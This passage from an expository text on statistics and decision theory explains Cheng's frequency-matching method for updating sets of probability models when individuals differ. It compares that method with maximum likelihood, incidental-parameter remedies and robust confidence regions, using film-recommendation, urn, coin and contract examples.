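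In a real sample, the share of likes will vary around one third. A high-appeal model fits best whenever the share exceeds 31.7%. With 300 users, the share is low enough for the true model to be kept about three times in ten. With 10,000 users, this happens less than once in a thousand, so a larger sample makes it more likely that the true model is discarded.

The gentler rules only delay this outcome. If one third of users like the film, a likelihood-ratio test removes the true model after about 90 users with a threshold of 1/10, and after about 270 with a threshold of 1/1,000. Relative maximum likelihood updating with α = 1/10 keeps a mixture of the true model and the fitted one, but Bayes' rule shifts weight within that mixture towards the better-fitting part, so the platform switches after about 43 users. The convergence theorem leads to the same conclusion. If the marginal of 1 is changed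 to 0.99 so that every outcome is possible, all the theorem's conditions can hold, and θ* is high appeal.

The failure depends on the numbers. If low appeal meant a marginal of 0.3 instead of 1/3, the true model would fit a long record best. But the failure also occurs in the 2022 version, where Cheng lets the high marginals lie anywhere from 0.6 to 1 and the platform chooses between a personalised film and a standard one that half of users like. Maximum likelihood updating again leads the platform to choose the personalised film, though only a third of users like it.

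### A white ball taken for a black one

With the refilled urns, suppose the fixed ball is white and every administrator happens to add three black balls. Each urn is then 60% black. After 100 draws, 60 of them black, the observer looks for the best explanation with each colour. In both cases she assumes that every black draw came from an urn with three added black balls, and every white draw from an urn with only one. If the fixed ball is black, the record has probability 0.8^60 × 0.6^40. If it is white, the probability is 0.6^60 × 0.8^40. The ratio is

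(4/3)^20, about 315,

in favour of black. With a threshold of 1/10, every surviving explanation gives black a probability above 96%.

In general, the observer concludes that the fixed ball is black if more than half of the draws are black. If the ball is white, the observer reaches this wrong conclusion whenever the administrators add more than 2.5 black balls on average. Epstein and Schneider illustrate the merits of the test with a share of 3/5, where it rejects as unlikely the possibility that every urn contained three added black balls. That would be a fair reason if the administrators chose at random. But the observer knows nothing about how they choose, and a shared habit or a cheap supply of black balls would be enough to make them all add three.

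The error may lead her to a worse choice later. Once she is sure that the fixed ball is black, she values a bet on black at 0.40 and prefers it to a certain 0.35. If the next administrator adds only one black ball, the bet wins with probability 0.20. Under the benchmark, which still allows for a white ball, she would have taken the 0.35.

### One parameter for each person

The fitted film model fits the data well because whoever built it looked up who had clicked like. The true model gives a probability of 15% to 10 of the 30 users liking the film, spread over roughly 30 million possible orders. Under the fitted model, 10 likes is the lowest number possible, the expected number is 22, and exactly 10 has a probability of about 1 in 90 million, all of it on the one order that occurred. Since each user has one response and one adjustable marginal, the platform can fit chance features of the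 sample as easily as real ones.

Cheng traces the problem to a result about estimation in Neyman and Scott's *Consistent Estimates Based on Partially Consistent Observations* (1948). They call a parameter *structural* if it appears in the distributions of infinitely many observations, and *incidental* if it appears in only finitely many. The film's appeal, low or high, is structural, and each user's marginal is incidental. An estimate is *consistent* if it converges to the true value as the sample grows. Maximum likelihood estimates are consistent under standard conditions when the number of parameters is fixed, but Neyman and Scott showed that they can be inconsistent when each new person adds a new parameter.

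In their example, someone uses one instrument to measure many different quantities and wants to know its precision. Say a nurse takes the blood pressure of N people twice each. Person *i* has a true level ξ_i, and both readings, x_i1 and x_i2, are normally distributed around it with the same variance σ². The best-fitting level for each person is the midpoint of the two readings. Each reading lies half the difference away from the midpoint, so the maximum likelihood estimate of the variance, the average squared distance over all 2N readings, is

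σ̂² = (1/2N) Σ 2 × ((x_i1 − x_i2)/2)² = (1/4N) Σ (x_i1 − x_i2)².

The difference between two independent readings has variance 2σ², so the squared differences average 2σ². The estimate therefore converges to 2σ²/4 = σ²/2, half the true variance. If the true variance is 100, the nurse's estimate will approach 50 as she measures more people. It is too low because the midpoint is always closer to the two readings than the person's true level is. With *n* readings per person, the limit is (*n* − 1)/*n* of the true variance, so the error shrinks only if each person gives more readings.

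*Revisiting the Neyman-Scott model* (2013) argues instead that the model is ill-defined with two readings per person, because the variance is defined in terms of individual levels that nobody can estimate consistently. It concludes that we should distrust any method that seems to succeed. This objection seems too strong. The difference between a person's two readings doesn't depend on that person's level, so we can estimate σ² directly from the spread of these differences.

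Incidental parameters are not always harmful either. In the earlier example of critics with unknown precision, each score has its own standard deviation, but all scores have the same mean. For any proposed quality of the film, each score's best-fitting standard deviation depends only on how far the score is from that quality. High and low scores therefore balance, and the maximum likelihood estimate converges to the true quality, whereas prior-by-prior updating leaves a wide interval. Neyman and Scott also found that the estimate converges to the true value when combining measurements of one constant from laboratories of different precision, although it need not be the most accurate estimate available.

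### Treating people as draws from one distribution

Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1956), in *Consistency of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator in the Presence of Infinitely Many Incidental Parameters*, assume that the incidental parameters are independent draws from one unknown distribution. The statistician then estimates that distribution and the structural parameter together, instead of estimating a separate value for each person. Kiefer and Wolfowitz prove that the maximum likelihood estimates of both are consistent under the usual regularity conditions, even when the distribution can have any shape.

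In the film example, a high-appeal user now has marginal 1 with some unknown probability and marginal 3/5 otherwise. Until the user's marginal is known, each such user likes the film with the same probability *q*, somewhere between 3/5 and 1. The platform may choose *q* to fit the record but can no longer vary it from user to user. After 10 likes from 30 users, the best-fitting *q* is 3/5, and the likelihood ratio correctly favours low appeal by about 77 to 1.

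The assumption achieves less for the urns. If the administrators' choices are draws from one distribution, a share of 60% black is equally likely under a black ball with an average of two added black balls and a white ball with an average of three added black balls. The observer therefore no longer concludes that the ball is black. Kiefer and Wolfowitz's theorem does not help her decide, because different explanations give the data the same distribution.

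This approach assumes a common distribution, which excludes cases like the first-week audience, where later users differ from earlier ones. Economists face a related choice with *panel data*, which follow the same people or firms over several periods. They can treat individual differences as random draws or give each individual a free parameter. According to *The behaviour of the maximum likelihood estimator* (2004), the first option requires the "unpalatable" assumption that the differences are uncorrelated with the explanatory variables, and the second brings back Neyman and Scott's problem. Chamberlain, in *Analysis of Covariance With Qualitative Data*, lets the distribution of the differences depend on those variables, but the economist must then specify how.

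### Removing or averaging out the differences

Sometimes the statistician can use a part of the data that doesn't depend on the incidental parameters, such as the differences between blood-pressure readings. As another example, suppose each user likes or dislikes each of two films, and the odds that user *i* likes the second are *r* times the odds for the first. The odds for the first may differ between users in any way. Among users who like exactly one of the films, the odds that it was the second are *r* to 1, whatever the user's general enthusiasm. If 75 of them liked only the second and 25 only the first, the estimate of *r* is 3. If the platform instead uses ordinary maximum likelihood and fits an enthusiasm parameter for every user, the estimate is the square of that ratio, *r* = 9.

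The likelihood given such a summary of each person's data is a *conditional likelihood*. Using it requires no assumption about how enthusiasm varies, but the ratio *r* must be the same for everyone. Pfanzagl's *On the Consistency of Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimators* gives conditions under which the method works when a suitable summary exists, but often there isn't one. In the original film example, each user responds only once, so conditioning on a user's number of likes would leave no data for comparing models.

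An *integrated likelihood* is available more widely. The statistician averages the likelihood over the incidental parameters with a weight function *g*:

L_I(ψ) = ∫ L(ψ, λ) g(λ; ψ) dλ,

where ψ is the structural parameter and λ stands for the incidental ones. With equal weight on every possible level, the blood-pressure estimate doubles and becomes correct. Berger, Liseo and Wolpert (1999), in *Integrated likelihood methods for eliminating nuisance parameters*, argue that the method deserves study in its own right and not only as a by-product of Bayesian analysis.

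De Bin, Sartori and Severini (2015), in *Integrated likelihoods in models with stratum nuisance parameters*, tested the method on simulated case-control data with 300 groups, each with one case and seven controls. Intervals that should have contained the true effect 95% of the time did so about 71% of the time with the ordinary likelihood, and about 95% with either an integrated or a conditional one. Their theory assumes that the number of people per group grows along with the number of groups, so it does not cover the case where every group is a single user with a single response.

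The result then depends heavily on the weights. Averaging evenly over all high-appeal patterns gives the right answer when the film has low appeal, but the same even weights led the Bayesian whose users all had marginal 0.6 to the wrong answer. Someone who turned to sets of models because she had no basis for such weights still has to supply them.

### Charging for flexibility

The platform could also subtract a penalty from the log-likelihood for each adjustable marginal. In the film example, a penalty between about 0.03 and 0.45 per user would lead to the right answer in the long run, whether the film has low or high appeal. A standard penalty may be too large. Akaike's information criterion subtracts 1 per parameter, so if each high-appeal marginal can lie anywhere from 0.6 to 1, a platform using it would still favour low appeal after 90 likes from 100 users. The platform would then keep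 to the mild recommendation and gain nothing from its data, though it would do no worse than the benchmark.

General-purpose penalties have a mixed record on Neyman and Scott's own problem. Minimum message length (MML) favours the hypothesis that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data. *MML is not consistent for Neyman-Scott* (2016) finds that it does no better on this problem than maximum likelihood, although the problem had long been considered a leading example of its success. *The typicality principle and its implications for statistics and data science* (2025) reports that a different penalty, based on how typical the data would be under each parameter value, resolves the problem.

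*Partial Consistency with Sparse Incidental Parameters* (2012) studies penalties in regressions where most of the incidental parameters are zero. A penalty can then shrink small apparent differences to zero and keep the few large ones. A platform could use this approach if it knew that nearly all its users shared one marginal. The platform in the film example does not know this, because under high appeal any pattern of 3/5 and 1 is possible.

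## Keeping the models whose average matches the observed frequencies

The fitted model that outperformed the true model in the film example accounts for every response, but it predicts far too many likes. Cheng proposes ignoring who liked the film and comparing each model's average prediction with the overall share of likes.

### The empirical distribution method

Let Φ(s) be the share of the N observed people who had outcome *s*. Each model P implies an expected value for that share, which is the average of the sample marginals:

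P̄(s) = (P₁(s) + P₂(s) + … + P_N(s)) / N.

Under the *empirical distribution method*, the decision-maker chooses a margin ε in advance and keeps a model if P̄(s) differs from Φ(s) by less than ε for every outcome *s*. In the 2022 version, Cheng calls the rule "average-then-update".

If all the models are i.i.d., this rule is nearly the same as maximum likelihood. Among models that let individuals differ, it keeps very different patterns as long as they have the right average. In the 2022 version of the film example, where the marginal probability of high appeal can lie anywhere from 0.6 to 1, an observed share of 80% leaves both the i.i.d. model with marginal 0.8 and the model in which users alternate between 0.6 and 1.

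In the main film example, the low-appeal model has an average of 1/3 and every high-appeal model has an average of at least 3/5. With a margin of 0.1, the platform keeps only the low-appeal model if 30% of users like the film, and only high-appeal models if 60% do. If 47% do, no model matches, and the platform would have to widen the margin or fall back on the benchmark.

### Why the true model survives

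The proof uses Kolmogorov's strong law of large numbers, which covers independent quantities with different distributions. Suppose X₁, X₂, … are independent, with means μ_i and variances σ_i². If the sum of σ_i²/i² over all *i* is finite, then with probability 1 the difference between the average of the X_i and the average of the μ_i tends to zero.

To apply the law, fix an outcome *s* and let X_i be 1 if person *i* has that outcome and 0 otherwise. The average of the X_i is then Φ(s). Under the true model, X_i has mean P_i(s) and variance P_i(s)(1 − P_i(s)), which is never more than 1/4. The sum in Kolmogorov's condition is therefore at most

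(1/4)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = π²/24, about 0.41,

whatever the marginals are. So Φ(s) − P̄(s) tends to zero with probability 1. There are only finitely many outcomes, so from some sample size onwards all the differences stay below ε, and the decision-maker keeps the true model for good.

Cheng calls this *accommodating the truth*. A revised set accommodates the true model if it contains that model, or if weighted mixtures of its members match or come arbitrarily close to the true probabilities of future outcomes. The weaker condition is enough because adding mixtures to the set does not change worst-case choices.

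The law holds even if the share of likes never converges. Suppose users arrive in blocks, each ten times as long as the one before, and the blocks alternate between marginal 3/5 and marginal 1. The share of likes then keeps swinging between about 0.64 and 0.96, but the true model's average swings with it, and the difference between them still shrinks to zero. Epstein and Schneider's convergence theorem for likelihood-ratio updating does not cover such a sequence, because it assumes that the shares converge.

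### The earlier examples again

With enough data, the platform keeps the true model and drops every model with the other level of appeal. If the film has low appeal, the platform recommends it mildly, as under the benchmark decision. If the film has high appeal, the platform switches to the aggressive recommendation and gains at least 1/2 per user. Either way, it earns no less than under the benchmark. Whether the same holds for other decisions depends on the acts available.

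The method also avoids the mistake of the Bayesian who gave each user's two possible marginals equal odds. In that example, the share of likes approaches 0.6, but every model in the lower set, which the Bayesian came to believe in, has an average of at most 0.5. A margin of 0.05 is therefore enough to rule out that whole set. The bet on the next user is then worth at least 0.6, so the decision-maker chooses it over the certain 0.55. Under the benchmark, she would have valued the bet at 0.4 and refused it.

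In the example of the refilled urns, the method can leave the colour of the unchanging ball open. After a long run in which 60% of draws are black, the observer keeps explanations in which that ball is black and others in which it is not, whereas the likelihood-ratio test would make her almost sure that it is black. If the share is 65% and her margin is small, only a black ball fits. She then values a bet on black at 0.40, whereas prior-by-prior updating would leave her with no idea of the ball's colour.

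All these results depend on the ties that the initial set places between people. Without them, the models that match the observed share would still allow every possible future.

### A test for finite samples

The proof doesn't give the sample size the platform needs or the width of the margin. If the margin is too narrow, the platform may drop the true model by bad luck, and if it is too wide, the platform learns little. Statisticians usually handle this trade-off with a *confidence region*, a set calculated from the data by a procedure that includes the true model with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

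One way to build such a region is to test every model separately and keep those that the data do not reject. This is manageable for i.i.d. models, because each has only one marginal. But in the film example, 30 users give 2^30 + 1 patterns of marginals, more than a billion, and the variance of the share of likes depends on the whole pattern. Each additional user roughly doubles the number of patterns.

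Cheng's *augmented i.i.d. test* replaces all this with two steps:

1. Build an ordinary confidence region for the marginal, as if the data were i.i.d.
2. Keep every model in the initial set whose average of the sample marginals falls inside that region.

For likes and dislikes, the region in step 1 is the *Wilson interval*. After *k* likes from N users, it contains every *p* for which

|k/N − p| ≤ z √(p(1 − p)/N),

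where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The platform therefore keeps a model if its average satisfies this inequality. With 30 users the results are as follows.

| Likes from 30 users | What the platform keeps | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 12 | Low appeal only | Mild |
| 13 to 15 | Low and high appeal | Mild |
| 16 or more | High appeal only | Aggressive |

Fewer than five likes would fit neither level of appeal and would be a reason to doubt the initial set. If the film has low appeal, the platform mistakenly recommends it aggressively only about 2% of the time. If it has high appeal and every user has marginal 3/5, the platform stays with the mild recommendation about 18% of the time, missing the gain but doing no worse than the benchmark.

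### Why differences between people do not spoil the test

Step 1 uses the wrong variance for a model whose marginals differ, but the test still has at least the stated coverage. For a given average, the share of likes varies most when everybody has the same marginal, so step 1 can only overstate the variance.

With two outcomes, the proof takes one line. Write p_i for user *i*'s probability of a like, p̄ for the average, and V for the average of (p_i − p̄)², which measures how much the users differ. Since the responses are independent, their variances add up, and

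variance of the share = (1/N²) Σ p_i(1 − p_i) = [p̄(1 − p̄) − V] / N.

An i.i.d. model with the same average has variance p̄(1 − p̄)/N. Differences between people therefore lower the variance by V/N. If half of the users are certain to like the film and the other half are certain to dislike it, the share is always exactly one half, so the variance is zero. Hoeffding already described this reduction in variance as well known in *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials*.

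Suppose half of the platform's users have marginal 3/5 and the other half have marginal 1. The average is 0.8, so the test allows for a variance of 0.16/N, but the true variance is only 0.12/N. The 95% interval will therefore cover the true average about 97.6% of the time in large samples.

More than two outcomes require a further argument, because the frequencies vary together. With *d* outcomes, the shares of the first *d* − 1 determine the last one. Their variances and covariances form a matrix. Let Σ̄ be the average of the users' own matrices, and let Σ̂ be the matrix for one person whose marginal is the average P̄. Cheng shows that the entry of Σ̂ − Σ̄ for outcomes *k* and *l* is

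(1/N) Σ_i (P_i(k) − P̄(k)) (P_i(l) − P̄(l)).

Now take any weighted sum of the shares, with weights a_k. Moving from the i.i.d. model to the varied one lowers its variance by 1/N times

(1/N) Σ_i [ Σ_k a_k (P_i(k) − P̄(k)) ]²,

which cannot be negative because it is an average of squares.

In large samples, the shares are approximately normal under either model, and the records that each test accepts fill an ellipse (or its equivalent in more dimensions) centred on P̄. The varied model has the smaller variance in every direction, so its ellipse lies inside the i.i.d. one. By the central limit theorem, the probability that the shares fall in the inner ellipse approaches 95% under the varied model. The augmented test uses the outer ellipse, so its limiting probability of accepting the record under that model is at least 95%.

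If the ellipse is hard to compute, the platform can build a separate interval for each outcome. With five possible star ratings, four intervals at 98.75% confidence give at least 95% confidence overall, though the combined region is usually larger than the ellipse.

Cheng defines this asymptotic guarantee separately for each true model, so it doesn't ensure that any one sample size is large enough for all of them. The normal approximation is poor when an outcome is very rare. For example, if each of 100 users dislikes the film with probability 0.00175, the 95% Wilson interval excludes the true value if even one of them dislikes it, which happens about 16% of the time.

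Anyone who needs a guarantee at every sample size can use Chebyshev's inequality instead. Because the variance of the share is at most 1/(4N), a margin of 2.24/√N contains the true average at least 95% of the time, however much people differ. With 100 users the margin is 0.22, more than twice the Wilson interval's margin of about 0.09 after 60 likes.

### Walley's coin

In a model that Cheng adapts from Walley, the probability of heads on toss *i* is

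(1 − d)θ + dψ_i.

The parameter θ is the same for every toss and may be anything from 0 to 1. The disturbance ψ_i may also be anything from 0 to 1 but can change from toss to toss, and the known number *d* sets how much it affects the probability of heads. If *d* is 0.2 and θ is 0.5, each toss has a probability of heads between 0.4 and 0.6. Before any data are observed, the next toss could have any probability of heads from 0 to 1.

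Suppose 60% of a very long run of tosses come up heads. Frequency matching keeps every θ for which some sequence of disturbances gives an average of 0.6. This requires 0.8θ to be at most 0.6 and 0.8θ + 0.2 to be at least 0.6, so θ lies between 0.5 and 0.75. The probability of heads on the next toss can be as low as 0.4 when θ is 0.5, and as high as 0.8 when θ is 0.75. In general, the forecast is the observed share of heads plus or minus *d*, cut off at 0 and 1.

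Half of this forecast's width comes from the next disturbance, which nobody could predict even if they knew θ. The other half comes from uncertainty about θ, which remains because the average of the past disturbances is unknown.

Maximum likelihood gives a narrower forecast. For each θ, the best-fitting disturbances are 1 whenever the coin came up heads and 0 whenever it came up tails. The average log-likelihood is then

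0.6 ln(0.8θ + 0.2) + 0.4 ln(1 − 0.8θ),

which is highest at θ = 0.65. The rule leaves only this value, so the forecast for the next toss runs from 0.52 to 0.72. It does so after 100 tosses as well as after a million, provided that exactly 60% are heads.

Now suppose that θ is really 0.5, that the disturbance was 1 on every toss in the sample, and that it will be 0 on the next. The probability of heads was then 0.6 on every toss in the sample, which explains the record, but it is only 0.4 on the next. The maximum likelihood interval excludes 0.4. Someone who relies on that interval will value a ticket that pays 1 for heads at 0.52 and prefer it to a certain payment of 0.50, although the ticket is worth only 0.40. The frequency-matching forecast includes 0.4, so someone who uses it will take the certain payment, as she would have without any data.

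In a finite sample, the augmented test widens the Wilson interval by *d* on each side. The table gives 95% intervals when 60% of tosses are heads and *d* is 0.2.

| Tosses | Wilson interval | Forecast for the next toss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 to 0.69 | 0.30 to 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 to 0.63 | 0.37 to 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 0.59 to 0.61 | 0.39 to 0.81 |
| Limit | 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.80 |

Most of the benefit of a larger sample comes early. After 1,000 tosses, the forecast is only 0.06 wider than it would be with unlimited tosses. A smaller *d* would narrow it much further, but we can't learn *d* from the tosses.

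### When outcomes may also influence one another

Cheng's method allows marginals to differ but assumes the outcomes are independent. Epstein, Kaido and Seo (2016), in *Robust Confidence Regions for Incomplete Models*, also allow for unknown dependence. They study economic theories that permit more than one outcome in the same circumstances without specifying how likely each one is.

Their leading example is the entry game described earlier, in which two firms decide whether to enter a market. It is always possible that both stay out, and it is possible that both enter if their costs are low enough, which has probability η. Economists often estimate such models by assuming that the markets are a well-behaved sample in which frequencies converge. Epstein and colleagues object that an analyst who doesn't understand how firms choose between equilibria has no basis for assuming anything about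 how the choices in different markets are related. For instance, firms might copy what happened elsewhere.

A *belief function* describes what the theory implies by giving each event the lowest probability consistent with the theory. This is the total probability of the circumstances in which the event must happen. No firm enters when costs are high, so the lowest probability of that outcome is 1 − η. Joint entry is never inevitable, so its lowest probability is 0, and its highest is η.

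Ordinary limit theorems do not apply to the outcomes, because the share of markets with joint entry may never converge. The share must still stay between 0 and η in the long run, by an existing law of large numbers for belief functions. Epstein and colleagues add a central limit theorem, which describes how far the share can stray outside those bounds in a finite sample.

The proof counts the markets where costs rule out joint entry, a number that does not depend on the firms' choices. Costs are i.i.d. across markets, so the ordinary central limit theorem applies to this count. The number of markets without entry is at least this count, however the firms choose in the other markets. In the worst case the two numbers are equal, which gives the lowest probability that any pattern of choices could produce.

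The resulting 95% confidence region contains every η (strictly between 0 and 1) for which

share of markets with joint entry ≤ η + 1.645 √(η(1 − η)/n).

Finding that both firms enter in 36 of 100 markets rules out values of η below about 0.29. It rules out no high values, because joint entry may have been possible in every market and the firms may have stayed out of most of them.

Epstein and colleagues also tested the method on simulated data with two outcomes, success and failure. The theory required success with probability 0.4, required failure with probability 0.4, and left the outcome open otherwise. In one version, all open cases in a long cluster became successes if the required successes were above their expected share, and failures otherwise, which amplified chance deviations. The table shows how often three nominal 95% regions contained the true parameters in 1,000 simulated data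 sets. The two standard methods assume that the sample obeys the usual limit theorems.

| Sample size | Epstein and colleagues | First standard method | Second standard method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 95.5% | 91.9% | 91.4% |
| 10,000 | 97.3% | 95.3% | 94.6% |
| 65,536 | 96.9% | 91.8% | 92.5% |

The shortfall is modest but persists in large samples, because clusters end at 256 and 65,536, where the deviations are largest. In this example, the robust region protects against the shortfall without being much larger than the two standard regions. With 100 observations, it is about 6% larger than one and 10% larger than the other, and with 65,536 all three are practically the same size.

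In Walley's coin example, the probability of heads for a given θ ranges from 0.8θ to 0.8θ + 0.2. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the method of Epstein and colleagues keeps values of θ from about 0.38 to 0.86. Cheng's test gives the same range to two decimal places because the two methods apply almost the same inequalities. So in this case, an analyst estimating θ can allow the disturbances to depend on one another with almost no loss of precision.

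Cheng's method has the advantage of working with any initial set of independent models, including sets that restrict how marginals vary from person to person. Epstein and colleagues need a set that leaves the choice in each case completely open, whatever happens in the others. They acknowledge that their region is probably too cautious for an analyst who can rule out some patterns of choices.

### What frequency matching costs

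Cheng's test is also cautious about rejecting models. According to the 2022 version of the paper, it keeps false models more often than a separate test of each model would. For example, if a model makes an outcome certain for 50 of 100 people and impossible for the other 50, exactly 50 people must have it, but the augmented test keeps the model if anywhere from 41 to 59 people do.

The method also ignores who had which outcome. Suppose a platform has shown a film to 50 people on phones and 50 on televisions. Under model A, phone users like it with probability 0.8 and television users with probability 0.4, and under model B these numbers are reversed. If 40 phone users and 20 television users like the film, this is strong evidence for A. But both models average 0.6, which matches the observed frequency, so the platform keeps both, and its worst-case estimate is that only 40% of future phone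 users will like the film.

Cheng suggests applying the method separately to subgroups known to differ, such as odd-numbered and even-numbered people. If the platform tests phone and television users separately, each at 97.5% to keep the overall level at 95%, it drops model B and expects 80% of future phone users to like the film.

The platform has to choose the subgroups before it looks at the responses. If it grouped users by whether they liked the film, the share of likes would be 100% in one group and 0% in the other. It would then drop any model that didn't match this split, including the true one, and would repeat the mistake of maximum likelihood. Very small groups are also a problem, because the observed share in a group of one is always 0 or 1 and gives very little information about that person's marginal.

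Frequency matching relies on a law of large numbers, which can fail when outcomes are strongly dependent. Suppose a single influential review decides whether every user likes the film or every user dislikes it, with equal probability. Each user likes the film with probability 1/2, but the share of likes is always 0 or 1, so with any margin below 1/2 the platform is certain to drop the true model. Cheng notes that the long-run result still holds when dependence is weak enough for a law of large numbers to apply, as in many processes where each outcome depends only on the one before.

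The finite-sample test is more fragile, and Cheng only conjectures that it extends to dependent outcomes. Its coverage can fall short even when only neighbouring outcomes are dependent. If each user has a marginal probability of 1/2 and users come in couples who always agree, the share of likes still converges to 1/2, but its variance is twice what the test assumes. A nominal 95% interval then contains the true value only about 83% of the time, and collecting more couples does not improve this.

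## Whether a smaller set of models gives better decisions

With enough responses, frequency matching leaves the platform with a smaller set that still contains the true model, and its film recommendations earn at least as much as the benchmark decision. This is not true of every decision, even when the smaller set contains the true model. How much the exceptions matter depends on the standard by which we judge a revision.

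### Judging choices by the true model

Cheng proposes judging the decision-maker's choice by its expected payoff under the true model, rather than by her own expectations. The decision-maker still chooses by the worst-case rule. A revision gives an *objective improvement* in a class of decisions if, under the true model, her revised choice never has a lower expected payoff than the benchmark decision and has a higher one in at least one case. Because she doesn't know which model is true, she wants this to hold whichever one it is.

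To meet this standard, the revised set has to accommodate the truth, even if she only ever chooses between one risky act and one fixed payoff, as when a regulator approves or rejects a drug. Suppose the revised set fails to do so, even after we add all mixtures of its members. By the separating hyperplane theorem, some flat surface then has the true model on one side and the whole revised set on the other. In terms of decisions, that surface is an act *f* and a fixed payoff *x* with

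E_P*[*f*] < *x* < min E_P[*f*],

where P* is the true model and the minimum runs over the revised set. With the revised set she takes *f*, which seems to be worth more than *x* under every remaining model. Without the data she would have taken *x*, because the initial set contains the true model, under which *f* is worth less. The revision has therefore made her worse off.

A revised set can lead to a bad decision even when each outcome's true probability lies within the range its models give. Suppose users rate a film bad, fair or good, and the revised set holds two models, with probabilities (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). The true probabilities are (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), each within the models' range for that rating. But both models make "fair" more probable than "bad" by 0.1, when it is actually less probable by 0.1. An act that yields 1 for fair, −1 for bad and 0 for good therefore has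 an expected value of 0.1 under both models, but its true expected value is −0.1. Someone who trusts the revised set would choose this act over a certain 0 and do worse on average.

### When narrowing always helps

Accommodating the truth is also sufficient for one class of decisions. Cheng calls a decision *monotone* if every available act *f* is a scaled and shifted version of a single payoff *g*:

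*f* = λ_f *g* + c_f, with λ_f ≥ 0.

In the recommendation example, let *g* be 1 for a like and 0 for a dislike. The aggressive recommendation has payoff 3*g* − 1 and the mild one has payoff *g*/2. A choice between one risky act and a fixed payoff is always monotone because the fixed payoff has λ = 0.

All the acts in a monotone decision have the same worst model, the one that gives *g* its lowest expected value. Narrowing the set can only raise that value, say from *a* to *a*′. If the revised set accommodates the truth, the true expected value of *g* is at least *a*′. If the decision-maker switches acts, the new act must have overtaken the old one between *a* and *a*′, so it has the larger λ. Its lead grows with the expected value of *g*, so it is also ahead at the true value. In the film example, *a* is 1/3, *a*′ is 3/5, and the aggressive recommendation takes the lead at 2/5.

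By the same argument, if two revised sets both accommodate the truth and one lies inside the other, the smaller one never leads to a worse choice in a monotone decision. The extra precision a platform gets from testing phone and television users separately can therefore improve such decisions but not worsen them, as long as its set still accommodates the truth.

Cheng applies the theorem to contracts. A firm hires a contractor of unknown productivity θ, whose output is θ times effort plus noise. Suppose effort *e* costs the contractor *e*²/2. The firm offers a base wage α and a share β of the output. The contractor then chooses effort βθ, which leaves the firm an expected profit of

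β(1 − β)θ² − α.

The firm's payoff from any contract is therefore a constant plus a multiple of θ². Suppose θ is at least 1, the contractor has no other income, and the firm wants even the least productive contractor to accept. If the average of θ² could be as low as 1, the worst-case rule selects β = 1, so the contractor pays the firm 0.50 in advance and keeps all the output. If past projects indicate that the average is at least 4, the firm lowers the contractor's share to 4/7 and expects to earn at least 1.14. But if the average is really 1, the firm earns only 0.41 from the new contract.

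The result requires that the acts share a worst model and that the difference between any two acts moves in one direction. Cheng extends it to some decisions that have both features but are not monotone in the strict sense. For example, the models may be ranked so that a higher model always shifts probability towards better outcomes. Every act must then have a higher payoff in better outcomes, and the difference in payoff between any two acts must either rise throughout or fall throughout as outcomes improve.

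### A correct narrowing that leads to a worse choice

Cheng's next decision does not meet these conditions. The platform must either include the film in its recommendations or remove it. Including it yields 1 for a user who likes it and −1 for one who doesn't. Removing it yields 0 if the user would have liked it and 1 if not. The initial set is the same as before.

| | Expected payoff at *p* = 1/3 | at *p* = 3/5 | at *p* = 1 | Worst case before data | Worst case if appeal is high |
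|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include | −1/3 | 1/5 | 1 | −1/3 | 1/5 |
| Remove | 2/3 | 2/5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The benchmark decision is to remove the film. Suppose every user in fact has marginal 3/5. After a long record, frequency matching rules out low appeal, so the platform compares 1/5 for including the film with 0 for removing it, and includes it. It earns 1/5 per user, whereas removal would have earned 2/5.

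The film does have high appeal, so the data did not mislead the platform. But the two options have their worst cases at opposite ends of the set. Dropping the low-appeal model raises the worst case of including the film from −1/3 to 1/5. It does not change the worst case of removing the film, which is a user who is certain to like it, because no sample can exclude such users.

The loss is still a poor reason to ignore the data. The benchmark removed the film because its appeal might have been low, and the data ruled that out. Including the film now risks a loss of 1/5 per user for a possible gain of 1, and does better on average than removing it if more than one in six of the later users is certain to like it. A Bayesian who gave the two high marginals equal probability would also include it.

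Options can also fail the condition when their payoffs never move in opposite directions from one outcome to another. In another of Cheng's examples, one option pays 0, 2 and 0 for three possible outcomes and a second pays −1, 1 and 1. If nothing is known about the outcome, the worst-case rule picks the first option. If data exclude the first outcome, it picks the second option, whose lowest payoff is now 1. But if the second outcome is certain to occur, the original choice would have paid 2 instead of 1.

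### What no revised set can guarantee

Cheng proves that such cases are unavoidable. Whenever the revised set is strictly smaller than the initial one but still leaves more than one possible future, it contains a model that, if true, makes the revised choice worse than the benchmark in some decision.

Only one kind of revised set improves every decision. With mixtures included on both sides, it must be the initial set shrunk evenly towards the true model:

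revised set = αP* + (1 − α) × initial set, with 0 < α ≤ 1.

For the next user, the initial forecasts run from 1/3 to 1. If the true probability is 3/5 and α is 1/2, the revised forecasts run from 7/15 to 4/5. An act's new worst-case value is α times its true value plus (1 − α) times its old worst-case value. An act that ranked below another on the old worst-case values can therefore rank above it on the new ones only if its true value is higher. In the example, the new worst-case value is −1/15 for inclusion and 1/5 for removal, so the platform correctly keeps removing the film.

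But shrinking the set towards 3/5 requires knowing that the truth is 3/5, and anyone who knew that could drop all the other models. Cheng also shows that a given revised set can have this property for at most one true future. In the film example, some models agree about the sample but disagree about later users, so no way of using the data can be safe for every decision.

A weaker guarantee holds whatever the options are. If the revised set accommodates the truth, the revised choice earns at least the benchmark decision's worst-case payoff in the original set. The revised choice's true payoff is no lower than its worst case in the revised set. That worst case is at least as good as the benchmark decision's in the same set, or the decision maker would not have switched, and shrinking the set cannot lower the benchmark decision's worst case. In the include-or-remove case, the guaranteed amount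 is 0 and the platform earns 1/5. Maximum likelihood updating does not preserve even this guarantee, since with a low-appeal film it leaves the platform with 0 instead of the guaranteed 1/6.

In the 2022 version, Cheng adds that the benchmark act cannot do better than the revised choice under every model in the revised set, because the revised choice must do better under the model in that set that is worst for the benchmark act. In the film example, the next user is certain to like the film under that model.

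### Choosing by regret

These results rely on the worst-case rule. Another cautious rule, *minimax regret*, is to choose the act whose largest expected regret over the set is smallest, where the *regret* of an act is how much it falls short of the best available act.

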